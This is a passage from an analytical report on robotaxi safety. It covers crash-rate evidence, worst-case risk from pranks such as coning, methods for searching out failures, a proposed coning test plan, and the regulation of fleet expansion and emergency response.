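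None of this necessarily applies to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) finds no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong. It also counts against the fear that the cars' habit of stopping makes them dangerous in everyday traffic. If it did, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end one another. Teoh and colleagues estimate that they did so 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes there may be no real difference. Jang finds that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times that someone rear-ends them.

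### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. This follows normal practice, because police data don't list vehicles that weren't touched, and the rule applies to both sides of the comparison. But it would exclude the crash on US 101, where the SUV struck the pickup and nothing touched the Waymo, though the comparison leaves out freeway crashes anyway. Delaying an ambulance doesn't count as a crash, and neither does passing a school bus unless the car hits someone.

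The figures also combine many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad release could make a previously safe car dangerous. Waymo replies on its safety page that combining versions is common in research on car safety and that splitting the miles by version leaves too few for firm conclusions. Both points are right. The faulty release behind the school bus recall would have been almost impossible to detect in the injury figures, since Waymo linked no collisions to it.

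The record covers an enormous amount of driving around careless or impatient people, but its largest gap for judging manipulation is that it includes hardly anyone who was trying to cause harm. Of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, only the one with the reversing SUV looked deliberate.

Waymo argues on the same page that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This argument is sound for common dangers, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, because a car that handled them badly would crash often. It doesn't work for dangers that are too rare to affect the overall crash rate.

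### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let *s* stand for a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a cone on the hood. Let *p*(*s*) be how often it occurs per million miles, and *h*(*s*) the harm to expect each time it does. The average risk adds up every situation:

*R*(average) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *h*(*s*)

A crash rate is an estimate of this sum. A very rare situation adds very little to the sum, however badly the car handles it.

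An opponent doesn't have to wait for the situation to occur. If *A* is the set of situations that the opponent can create, the worst-case risk is the harm from the most damaging one:

*R*(worst case) = max *h*(*s*), for *s* in *A*

The worst case does not depend on *p*(*s*), the frequency of each situation. Driving more miles gives a better estimate of the average, but it puts no limit on the worst case unless the cars have already encountered the situations an opponent would choose.

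For example, Waymo's rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose its software has a hidden flaw that some unusual arrangement of objects triggers once in 100 million miles, and that the car then hits someone half the time.

| Measure | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Chance of an injury crash when the arrangement is present | Close to zero | 50% |
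| Injury crashes if someone sets it up for 200 cars in one night | Close to zero | 100 |

The flaw raises the average injury crash rate by less than 1%. Over 271 million miles, it would have caused one or two of the roughly 180 recorded injury crashes, and chance alone could shift that total by about 26 in either direction. But 100 injury crashes are as many as the fleet normally has in 37 weeks at its current pace of about 4 million miles a week.

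The flaw is invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's software contains one like it. The example shows only that a fleet with this flaw and a fleet without it would have practically the same crash record. The example also depends on nobody noticing the attack in time to stop it, although Waymo would presumably suspend service after the first few crashes.

Worst-case risk also has a problem, because it can make anything look unsafe. Someone who drops a rock from an overpass can kill a human driver, and no car is safe from a bomb. The measure is useful only if *A* is limited, for example to what one person can do with $100 and an evening. Within that limit, the known tricks against robotaxis mostly cause delays, while the known ways to hurt a human driver are far worse. The main difference with robotaxis is that someone could spend much more to find a flaw and then share it with others, who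 might exploit it for $100.

In a comment on his newsletter, Koopman predicts that for years the public will judge robotaxis one incident at a time, regardless of the overall statistics. He doesn't think this is the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. The average is the better guide for deciding whether to ride in a Waymo. But when assessing the risk of manipulation, individual incidents deserve more attention than their share of the crash total would suggest, because someone may be able to repeat them on purpose.

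The argument's conclusion is therefore right in one respect. Waymo's crash record would overstate the cars' robustness if anyone used it to show that they can withstand an opponent. This would be true even if no cone had ever stopped a car, because the record includes few encounters with opponents.

### How much each weakness reveals

The table rates the evidence for what each weakness suggests about robotaxis.

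| Weakness | What it is evidence of | How strong the evidence is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones and people stop a car | The car strongly prefers stopping and cannot clear some obstacles itself | Strong | Whether it perceives the street well, and whether anyone could make it hit someone |
| Fifty fake orders fill a street | Dispatch did not check for crowding | Moderate, since the organizer is the only source | How well the cars drive |
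| Dozens or hundreds of cars stop at once | The cars depend on shared systems and limited staff | Strong | How well each car copes when those systems work |
| A car stays put when moving would be safer | Poor judgment about when a stop is harmful | Moderate, from a few well-documented cases | How often this happens |
| Cars miss lane closures, school buses or floods | Gaps in handling rare situations | Strong that the gaps exist, weak on how often they matter | Whether an attacker could exploit them |
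| Stickers, lasers and signs fool sensors or models in tests | Individual components can make serious errors | Strong for the systems tested, weak for robotaxis | How a complete robotaxi would respond |

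## Searching for failures before the public finds them

Waymo's crash record covers only situations its cars have already encountered. To learn beforehand how the cars would respond to a new prank or a citywide blackout, engineers have to create one in a simulator, on a test track or in a drill.

### Why driving more miles is not enough

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start with the simplest case, a fleet that never kills anyone. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers could still get through *n* miles by luck, so it has to drive far enough to bring the chance of that down to 5%:

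*R*ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. This makes *R* 0.9999999891 and *n* about 275 million miles. It would take 100 cars 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 mph.

The safer human drivers are, the more miles the fleet needs. The table applies the formula to 2025 rates from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and the agency's early 2026 figure, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

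| Human drivers | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| California, 2025 | 1.11 | 270 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |

State averages mix rural highways with city streets, so the right figure for a particular city would be different again.

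Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so it now covers 272 million miles in 16 months. It had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, but its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes. Two deaths, whoever was at fault, raise the requirement to about 572 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, or about 53 years at Waymo's current pace. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the 275-million-mile requirement falls to 3.9 million miles for injuries, and the evidence on them is correspondingly stronger.

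Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's reminder that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. A new software release breaks this assumption. If a release lasts four weeks and the fleet drives 16 million miles without a death, we can conclude only that the release kills fewer than about 19 people per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. Most of the code carries over from the previous release, so the earlier miles are still some evidence of the new release's safety, but it is hard to say how much.

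The assumption also fails in a new city. Waymo's fleet of about 100 cars in Denver drives perhaps 100,000 miles a week, if those cars match the average for the whole fleet. At Colorado's rate of 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 234 million miles, which would take 45 years.

### Replaying real drives with changes

One alternative is to reuse recorded drives. Engineers turn a car's recording into a simulated scene, with the position and speed of everything in it, and let the new software drive through it. Then they change something and run the scene again. Waymo (2022) describes staging a scene on its test track, such as a pedestrian breaking away from a group outside a restaurant, and then altering people's positions or speeds until the car has to take urgent action to avoid a collision. It uses the same process for hazards that its cars encounter on the road.

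A recording of the Denver man's cones would be a good test case. Engineers could widen the gap between two cones by 10 centimeters at a time to find out how wide it must be before the car drives through, or remove the Corolla to see whether the cones alone block the car.

People in a replayed recording can't react to the new software. If it stops earlier than the old software did, the recorded pedestrian keeps walking as if nothing had changed. Engineers can replace that pedestrian with a simulated one who responds, but then the result depends on how well the simulation imitates people. Replay also has to start from a past event, so it would not have revealed coning before somebody put a cone on a car.

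### Libraries of scenarios

Companies also write scenarios from scratch. In an early account in Communications of the ACM, Waymo mentions more than 20,000 simulated scenarios, each recreating a situation that might take hundreds of thousands of miles to encounter on public roads.

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan has published a small library of test cases. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills such as turning right and responding to a pedestrian. To test its response to another car cutting in, they took 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset and noted how hard the drivers had braked. They then generated 36 test cases, favoring those that required unusually hard braking, and ran each case three times. Autoware failed the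 skill if there was a collision in any run.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. When pedestrians crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's, so the score is weak evidence about robotaxis.

The pass rule is more relevant here because it counts only collisions. Autoware passed the cut-in test although it overreacted in 81% of cases. It also passed the crosswalk test, where it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. The researchers recorded this excessive caution but did not count it as failure. Under the same rule, a car that stayed stopped behind a cone would pass a coning test.

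### Test tracks with staged obstructions

Some tests need a real car, because a simulated cone has no weight and cannot slide off the hood. Waymo has a 113-acre test site called Castle on a former air base. Waymo (2020) describes staging rare events there, such as garbage falling out of a truck ahead or a person walking out of a portable toilet into the street. Staff also use the track to check the simulator. They recreate scenes that the software has already completed in simulation and look for small differences in how the car behaves (Waymo, 2020).

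Dangerous scenes are difficult to stage because a mistake could hurt somebody. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided this risk by driving a real car on two empty tracks while its software received simulated traffic.

Track tests are slow, however, and they include only what the staff think of putting on the track. Liu and colleagues also track-tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. They had the resources to test only two skills, and the car passed on both, but it was a consumer model rather than a robotaxi.

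### Simulators that learn

Older simulators contain only the objects that programmers have built for them. A world model is a neural network that has learned from video how scenes look and change, and can generate new ones. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera images and lidar data. It can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

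In Waymo's closed-loop simulation, what the car does affects what it sees next. Waymo pairs the simulator with the Critic, which evaluates the driving and identifies weaknesses. When Waymo introduced its world model, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver but billions of miles in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

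A generated scene can look convincing and still be wrong in a way that affects how the car behaves. For example, a cone on the hood is much closer to the sensors than almost anything in ordinary driving footage. If the simulated lidar handles close objects badly, the car might pass in simulation and fail on the street, or the reverse.

People in simulated emergencies may also behave unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing simulations of dangerous situations show road users behaving and moving, and in which situations they include. Its method, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. A company could similarly use its footage of pranks to make simulated pranksters behave like real ones.

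### Letting software look for failures

In all of these methods, somebody has to choose what to test, but automated search leaves much of that choice to a program. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies one form of this, adaptive stress testing, to a car approaching a crosswalk. The program keeps changing the car's surroundings until the car crashes, and looks for the most likely way this could happen.

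Until recently, researchers had tried such methods mainly on simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial system, the planner that drives Torc Robotics' trucks. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search works as follows:

1. At each moment, the program adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is.
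2. The truck's planner, which the researchers did not modify, responds to the false position.
3. If the truck avoids a collision, the program loses points, and it loses more the farther apart the vehicles stayed. It also loses points for errors that a real sensor would be unlikely to make.
4. The program adjusts its choices and tries again.

They compared this with random errors and with diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion method starts with 500 random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process.

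| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | None | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | About 2 cents |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | About 52 cents |

Adaptive stress testing takes little compute but tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and in this test it relied on much less likely errors. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more plausible. Of the nine collisions it found, four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the other five were failures of the planner.

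These results don't mean that Torc's trucks crash in 95% of cut-ins, because the program was trying to cause collisions and the researchers used the largest errors that a safety requirement might allow instead of measuring a real sensor. For a vehicle 50 meters ahead, the typical error was 2 meters. Because the program could only move the other vehicle, it also couldn't discover whether a cone on the hood would stop the truck.

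Feng and colleagues search for failures by controlling the surrounding traffic instead. Their program learns when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. This is difficult to learn from ordinary driving because very few moments affect whether a crash happens. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, discards the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the total in one experiment, and trains the program on the rest. In simulated highway drives of 400 meters, the trained program raised the chance of a crash from about one in 6.3 million to one in 312.

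In a 2026 successor to this work, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulated town where human drivers crash about as often as real ones in Michigan. Autoware crashed roughly three times per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times as often as people do. The search also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. A search for crashes can therefore also uncover needless stops, if someone checks the results for them.

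### Recovering the true failure rate

A test that makes failures 10,000 times more common overstates the real failure rate unless the results are corrected. Importance sampling does this by giving each failure a weight equal to how likely the run would be in real traffic divided by how likely it was in the test.

Take a failure that happens in one of every million encounters with a construction zone. In ordinary simulation, engineers would need about 100 million runs to see it 100 times. Suppose that they change the simulation so that it happens once in 100 runs. Each failure is now 10,000 times too common, so it gets a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs they should see about 100 failures, and the estimated rate is

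(100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This is the true rate, found with a ten-thousandth of the runs. Chance would typically shift the count of 100 failures by about 10, so the estimate should be within 20% of the truth 95% of the time. In practice, Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 simulated drives on average to reach a precision that would have taken 190 million ordinary ones.

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed real-world frequencies. If the troublesome arrangement of cones is ten times as common in Denver as in the engineers' data, the true failure rate there is ten times the estimate, and the simulation won't reveal the mistake. The estimate also omits any failure that the search never triggers, however common it is on the street.

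### Looking for the cheapest attack

The weights in importance sampling have no meaning against an opponent, because the frequency of an attack depends on what people know and want. Before July 2023, people almost never put cones on robotaxis' hoods, so importance sampling would have given coning a weight close to zero. Then activists posted a video, and no amount of earlier traffic data could have predicted the result. The frequency can change again whenever somebody posts a new trick.

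*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of all possible situations is dangerous, regardless of how often each occurs. That share helps estimate how quickly someone would find a weakness by trial and error. If 1% of the possible arrangements of objects around a car cause a failure, a person trying them at random needs about 100 attempts on average. Even a small share is not very reassuring, because the person has to find such an arrangement only once.

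It makes more sense to ask how little an attacker has to spend. If *c*(*a*) is the cost of an attack *a* in money, time, skill and risk of arrest, testers should look for

the minimum of *c*(*a*), over all attacks *a* that succeed.

Testers have to define a successful attack separately for each goal. Stopping one car for 10 minutes costs almost nothing, and filling a street with 50 cars cost Riley Walz's group $250. The cost of using a sticker or a laser to make a robotaxi hit someone is unknown.

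With a fairly small change, adaptive stress testing could search for cheap attacks. The program would lose points for expensive actions instead of unlikely ones, so an attack using a cardboard box would score better than one using a laser. Engineers would still have to specify the available objects and actions and what each costs.

This approach is also a good way to judge a fix. If a company teaches its cars to recognize an orange cone on the hood and activists switch to a cardboard box, the easiest attack still takes almost no effort, and the fix has achieved very little. If a fix forces an attacker to stay beside the car the whole time, the attack demands much more, because the attacker loses an evening and appears on every camera.

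### Inviting outsiders to attack

Engineers who know how a car is meant to work may not think of sitting on it. A company can hire a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Teenagers and cycling activists might be as useful on the team as security professionals. The company can give the members $100 and an evening to stop as many cars as they can. They could start on a closed track and later try empty cars on quiet streets, with a supervisor who can end the test.

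A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses privately. It works well for websites because people can experiment on their own accounts without bothering anyone. It would suit a robotaxi company's app and dispatch system for the same reason. A bounty for dispatch flaws might have persuaded Walz to report his idea instead of trying it. Bounties are harder to run for the cars themselves, since a tester on a public street could strand a passenger or block an ambulance. The company could instead invite people who submit promising ideas to try them on its test track.

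Bounty programs usually pay most for the most severe flaws. A robotaxi company should also pay well for reports of pranks that anybody could copy, even if each one delays only a single car.

Researchers could do more of this work in public. Wong and colleagues, who attacked driving agents in a simulator, propose a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit agents that withstand them. Everyone would use the same simulated streets, so the results would be comparable. But since similar methods stopped all three agents the researchers tested, publishing the attacks that are best at stopping agents might also help people who want to stop real cars.

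Security testers also need to check how an attack changes the way the car drives. Zhang and colleagues map how an error in one component passes to the next. For example, an attacker who cannot fake an object right in front of the lidar may still be able to fake a moving one farther away. If the software predicts that this object will cross the car's path, the car may brake hard, which testing the lidar alone would miss.

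Good performance in normal conditions doesn't show which system will best withstand an attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models to predict the path a car should take through an intersection, then ran them live in an Audi Q8 without letting them control it. All three were normally accurate to within about 8 centimeters. The researchers then made small changes to the models' inputs, such as shifting the position of a nearby car by up to 5 centimeters. The most effective attack moved the end of the predicted path by more than 5 meters in many cases and by nearly 8 in the worst. The size of the error depended on the model and the intersection, and couldn't be predicted from the models' normal accuracy. This attack assumes that somebody can alter data inside the car, so it is a test of the models rather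 than a realistic prank.

### Rehearsing overloads and outages

The company could drill its remote assistants without using any cars. Through a training system, it could replay the requests its cars sent during the San Francisco blackout, first at the original pace and then faster until the waits become unacceptable. In the earlier example of 10 assistants who each take 30 seconds per request, the average wait reaches 30 seconds at about 18.5 requests a minute, only 16% more than the 16 a minute they can answer almost at once. A team that seems to have plenty of capacity can therefore run short after a small increase in requests.

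The drill should simulate an outage across the planned fleet rather than the current one, because the confirmation checks that caused the backlog had worked in smaller outages. Waymo has not said whether it had rehearsed a large outage, but a full-scale drill would probably have exposed the problem. The blackout affected 829 cars when the fleet had around 3,000. The same share of a 20,000-car fleet would be about 5,500 cars. That estimate is pessimistic because much of the growth will be in other cities, but this is appropriate for a drill.

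The staff should also practice with some of their own tools missing. In a drill, firefighters could call the hotline while the cars are requesting help, and a third of the assistants could be offline because their building has lost power. City officials and fire crews should take part. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but training people to move one stalled car doesn't show what happens when hundreds stall at once.

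Outage drills do need cars. Some internet companies deliberately switch off their own servers to check that the rest of the system keeps working, a practice known as chaos engineering. A robotaxi company could cut a car's mobile connection while it drives in the fast lane of a test track. The car should reach the shoulder without help. The company should also send a few test cars a mistaken command to stop immediately, and check that they don't stop in a fast lane. These tests would cover the two main explanations for the Wuhan outage.

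### What the companies have published

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company uses 12 acceptance criteria to decide whether its cars are ready, and repeats the analysis before every safety-relevant software update, expansion to a new area or introduction of a new vehicle. Repeating it is a sensible answer to Strigini's point about systems that change.

Much less is public about how Waymo tests for deliberate interference. The falling garbage and the elephant don't involve anyone trying to interfere with the car, so they don't show whether anyone at Castle has put a cone on a car's hood. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed what Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had disclosed about their testing and concluded that the details of their test protocols are largely unavailable to the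 public.

That review does not cover how Zoox, Tesla or Baidu test their cars, and each would have something different to demonstrate. Zoox's vehicle has no hood to put a cone on, so placing cones on the road would be a better test. Tesla's remote staff can drive a slow-moving car, so a test should establish whether they can get it out of a ring of cones, and whether this is safe with people standing nearby. Baidu had not disclosed by early September 2026 what it changed after the Wuhan outage. It needs to show that a fault cannot strand its cars in fast lanes again.

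### A test plan for coning

A thorough test of coning would be fairly cheap. The following variations would separate the possible explanations for why cones work and cover most of what pranksters have done:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Object | Orange cone; gray cone; tall box; flat box |
| Position | On the hood; on the ground against the bumper; in a ring around the car; in a row with room to drive past |
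| People | Nobody; an adult standing 1 meter away; a child-sized dummy crouching in front of the bumper |
| Conditions | Day; night; rain |
| Street | Quiet side street; busy lane with other test vehicles |

There are 288 combinations. Running each one three times, at 5 minutes per run, would take 72 hours of track time, or about nine working days. Running the same combinations in the simulator would show whether it handles close objects correctly. If the simulator results match the track results, engineers can try thousands of further variations in the simulator.

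The pass criteria have to cover both safety and availability, or a car that never moves will pass. Reasonable ones might be:

| Situation | The car passes if |
|---|---|
| Any run | It never touches a person or dummy |
| Any object that stops the car | Within 10 seconds, it sends remote assistance a request that correctly describes the object and its position |
| Object on the hood, nobody near the car | Within 2 minutes, it rolls to the curb at no more than 2 mph |
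| Ring of cones with no safe gap | It stays where it is and requests a crew |
| Row of cones with room to pass | It stays out of any lane that the cones close and continues if another lane is open |
| Somebody removes the object | It drives on within 15 seconds, without a restart |

Rolling to the curb with a cone on the hood is the most debatable of these. A cone that falls off at 2 mph is unlikely to hurt anyone, and a car at the curb obstructs the street much less than one in the middle of it. Two minutes is also California's threshold for a stoppage event. But the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was also trying to pull over. The car should therefore move only if its sensors have had a clear view of the space around and beneath its front since before the object appeared. The crouching dummy tests this rule. If the car moves even once while the dummy is in front of it, the company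 should drop the maneuver and send a crew instead.

After any fix, a red team should try to stop the car again with whatever else it can find for free. The company should also keep some variations secret from the engineers who write the fix. Otherwise the engineers may make the car handle only the four objects in the test, leaving it vulnerable to others, such as a trash bag.

The last check is whether the fix has made the car ignore genuine cones. This is easiest to check if the fix applies only to objects on the hood. A fix meant to distinguish fake cones on the road from genuine ones needs far more testing.

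According to Kalra and Paddock's formula, the car must get through 2,995 genuine closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000. Staging that many on a track would take months, but a large fleet probably records enough real closures to replay. The recordings need to be varied, since 3,000 of the same roadworks would provide little more evidence than one. Staff should also stage a few dozen difficult closures on the track, including a freeway closure at full speed, a row with several cones knocked over, and a road worker who unloads cones from an ordinary car.

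Engineers should run the old and new software on the same recordings and compare the results closure by closure, because the totals can hide new mistakes. If the old version enters 10 closed lanes and the new one enters 9, the new version may have corrected 8 of the old mistakes and made 7 new ones. If the new software drives into any closure that the old software avoided, engineers should hold the release until they understand why.

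## Deciding whether a fleet may grow

A company with good test results may still need a regulator's permission to expand. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. One may approve an expansion before the other. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo drive across the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but the company still needed the commission's approval to open in San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). The DMV's new rules of April 2026 left the commission's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

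### What needs permission in California

A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, later changes, such as adding a new area or type of road, require another 25,000 test miles. These minimums stop companies that have barely tested, but they are too few miles to reveal much about rare failures, since Waymo's whole fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

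The company must also satisfy the DMV that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury." The last two words matter for stopped cars, because a robotaxi that injures nobody itself may still make a patient's injury worse by blocking an ambulance.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lists the changes that need a new approval. They include a new type of road, a new area, different hours, a new vehicle model and an increase in top speed of more than 15 mph, but not a larger fleet. An application may mention the expected fleet size, but the list would not stop Waymo from putting five times as many cars on streets where it already operates. The DMV can cut a fleet afterward if something goes wrong.

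Cities have even less say. The company must tell local authorities in writing where, when and under what conditions its cars will drive, but it does not need their consent.

### A safety case for blocked cars

The main document in an application describes the company's safety case. It must cover hardware and software faults, the limits of the driving function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

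A safety case starts with a claim, which should be precise enough to be proved false. "Blocked cars will not obstruct emergency crews" is too vague, because any stopped car might obstruct someone for a few seconds. A better claim is "When a stopped robotaxi is in an emergency crew's way, the crew can get past within two minutes in at least 99% of cases."

The argument explains why the claim should be true, and each step needs evidence. It also helps to write down the doubt that would defeat each step:

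| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can see the car's surroundings answers the crew within 30 seconds | Times for every hotline call, including calls during drills | Whatever stopped the cars has also tied up the people who answer |
| Within another 90 seconds, that person moves the car or lets the crew move it | Timed trials with fire crews, including cars with cones around them | The car has no way out, for instance because other robotaxis surround it |
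| Both steps work when hundreds of cars stop at once | A drill at the planned fleet size | The company has practiced only with single cars |

Each step has to be more reliable than the overall claim. If the first two steps each work 99% of the time, independently of each other, both work in only about 98% of cases. For both to work 99% of the time, each would need to work about 99.5% of the time.

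A cone alone should not defeat this case, because a firefighter can pick it up. Fifty cars in a dead-end street would be a harder problem, because even if all of them are ordered to leave, those farther in must wait for the cars nearest the exit to go.

The first step would have failed during the San Francisco blackout. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) puts the total length of dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo's hotline at two hours and 36 minutes. That is about five minutes per call, most of it on hold. One ambulance crew called at 5:28 PM to have a Waymo moved, then called again at 5:55 PM to ask when help would arrive.

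The blackout may not have been exceptional. SFMTA also describes an emergency six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo's changes since the blackout make a surge of requests less likely, but they don't show that someone will answer the hotline if a surge happens anyway. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of calls get an answer within 30 seconds, the company would need 299 timely answers in a row. Most of them should come from drills, because 299 calls on quiet afternoons wouldn't show whether calls get answered during a surge.

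### Do the standards cover a traffic cone?

The DMV's definition of a safety case refers to "relevant standards and best practices" without naming any. Several standards might apply, but because of how they divide up risks, coning falls near the limits of their scope.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, deals specifically with safety cases for self-driving vehicles. It lists many hazards that a developer has to address, including some involving people outside the car. A developer who followed it carefully would be unlikely to overlook cones. But it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it sets no limit on how long a car may block a street.

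ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. It includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate abuse and cybersecurity threats. Under this standard, a developer should consider whether a road crew's cone could make a car stop dangerously in a fast lane, but can argue that the same cone placed by a prankster falls outside it.

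ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) sets out how to protect a vehicle's electronics from attack. One of its methods rates how easy an attack is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it takes. Coning would rate as close to the easiest possible attack. The standard also counts disruption of the vehicle's operation as a harm, alongside injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Its method therefore suits coning very well, although a cone does not attack any electronics. The standard does not cover the company's dispatch servers.

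UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling vehicles in the countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan but not the United States. Its list of threats includes attacks that stop a server from providing services the vehicles rely on. Riley Walz's fifty ride orders had a similar effect on one street, but the orders were valid and the server worked as intended.

California's definitions have similar gaps. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives examples of "misuse mitigation" that are mostly guidelines and education for passengers and vehicle owners, which would not reach a stranger who uses a cone to stop a car. Its definition of cybersecurity covers "backend logistics" and remote assistance, but only against cyber threats to electronic components.

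| Standard or rule | Cone on the hood | Flood of ride orders |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Probably covered | Covered if the crowding creates a hazard |
| ISO 21448 | Covered as an accident, probably not as a prank | Probably not |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Not clearly | Outside its scope |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | Arguable |
| California's rules | Only under the general duty to be safe | Arguable |

A company can therefore follow most of these standards without testing how its cars respond to a cone on the hood. California could close much of the gap by including people outside the car in its examples of misuse, and ride orders placed with no intention of riding in its examples of cybersecurity issues.

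### Rules in other places

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports on cars in service. These requirements would assess a fleet more broadly than a cybersecurity check, but coning would still matter mainly where stopping creates a safety risk.

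The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, allows approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means 1,500 of each type per year. This directly limits growth, though the limit applies to each type of vehicle and not to the number of vehicles in a city.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets. Before granting a permit for a passenger service, officials must consult the affected emergency services, so a fire chief can object before the first car arrives. Taxi-like services also need the consent of local licensing authorities. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

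Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA usually steps in afterward, through investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require a safety case for automated driving.

### Duties at an emergency scene

Since July 1, 2026, robotaxi companies in California have had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a device that lets a firefighter standing beside it reach those staff just as quickly. Staff must be able to immobilize the car, let the firefighter move it, or make it move as the firefighter directs.

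Under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, a company also has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out of an area that an emergency official has marked to avoid. The deadline is for sending the instruction, not for the cars to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed its original wording after commenters objected that it went further than the law. The DMV's announcement of the rules goes further again, saying that cars inside the area must exit and that the department may restrict or suspend a company whose cars violate the order.

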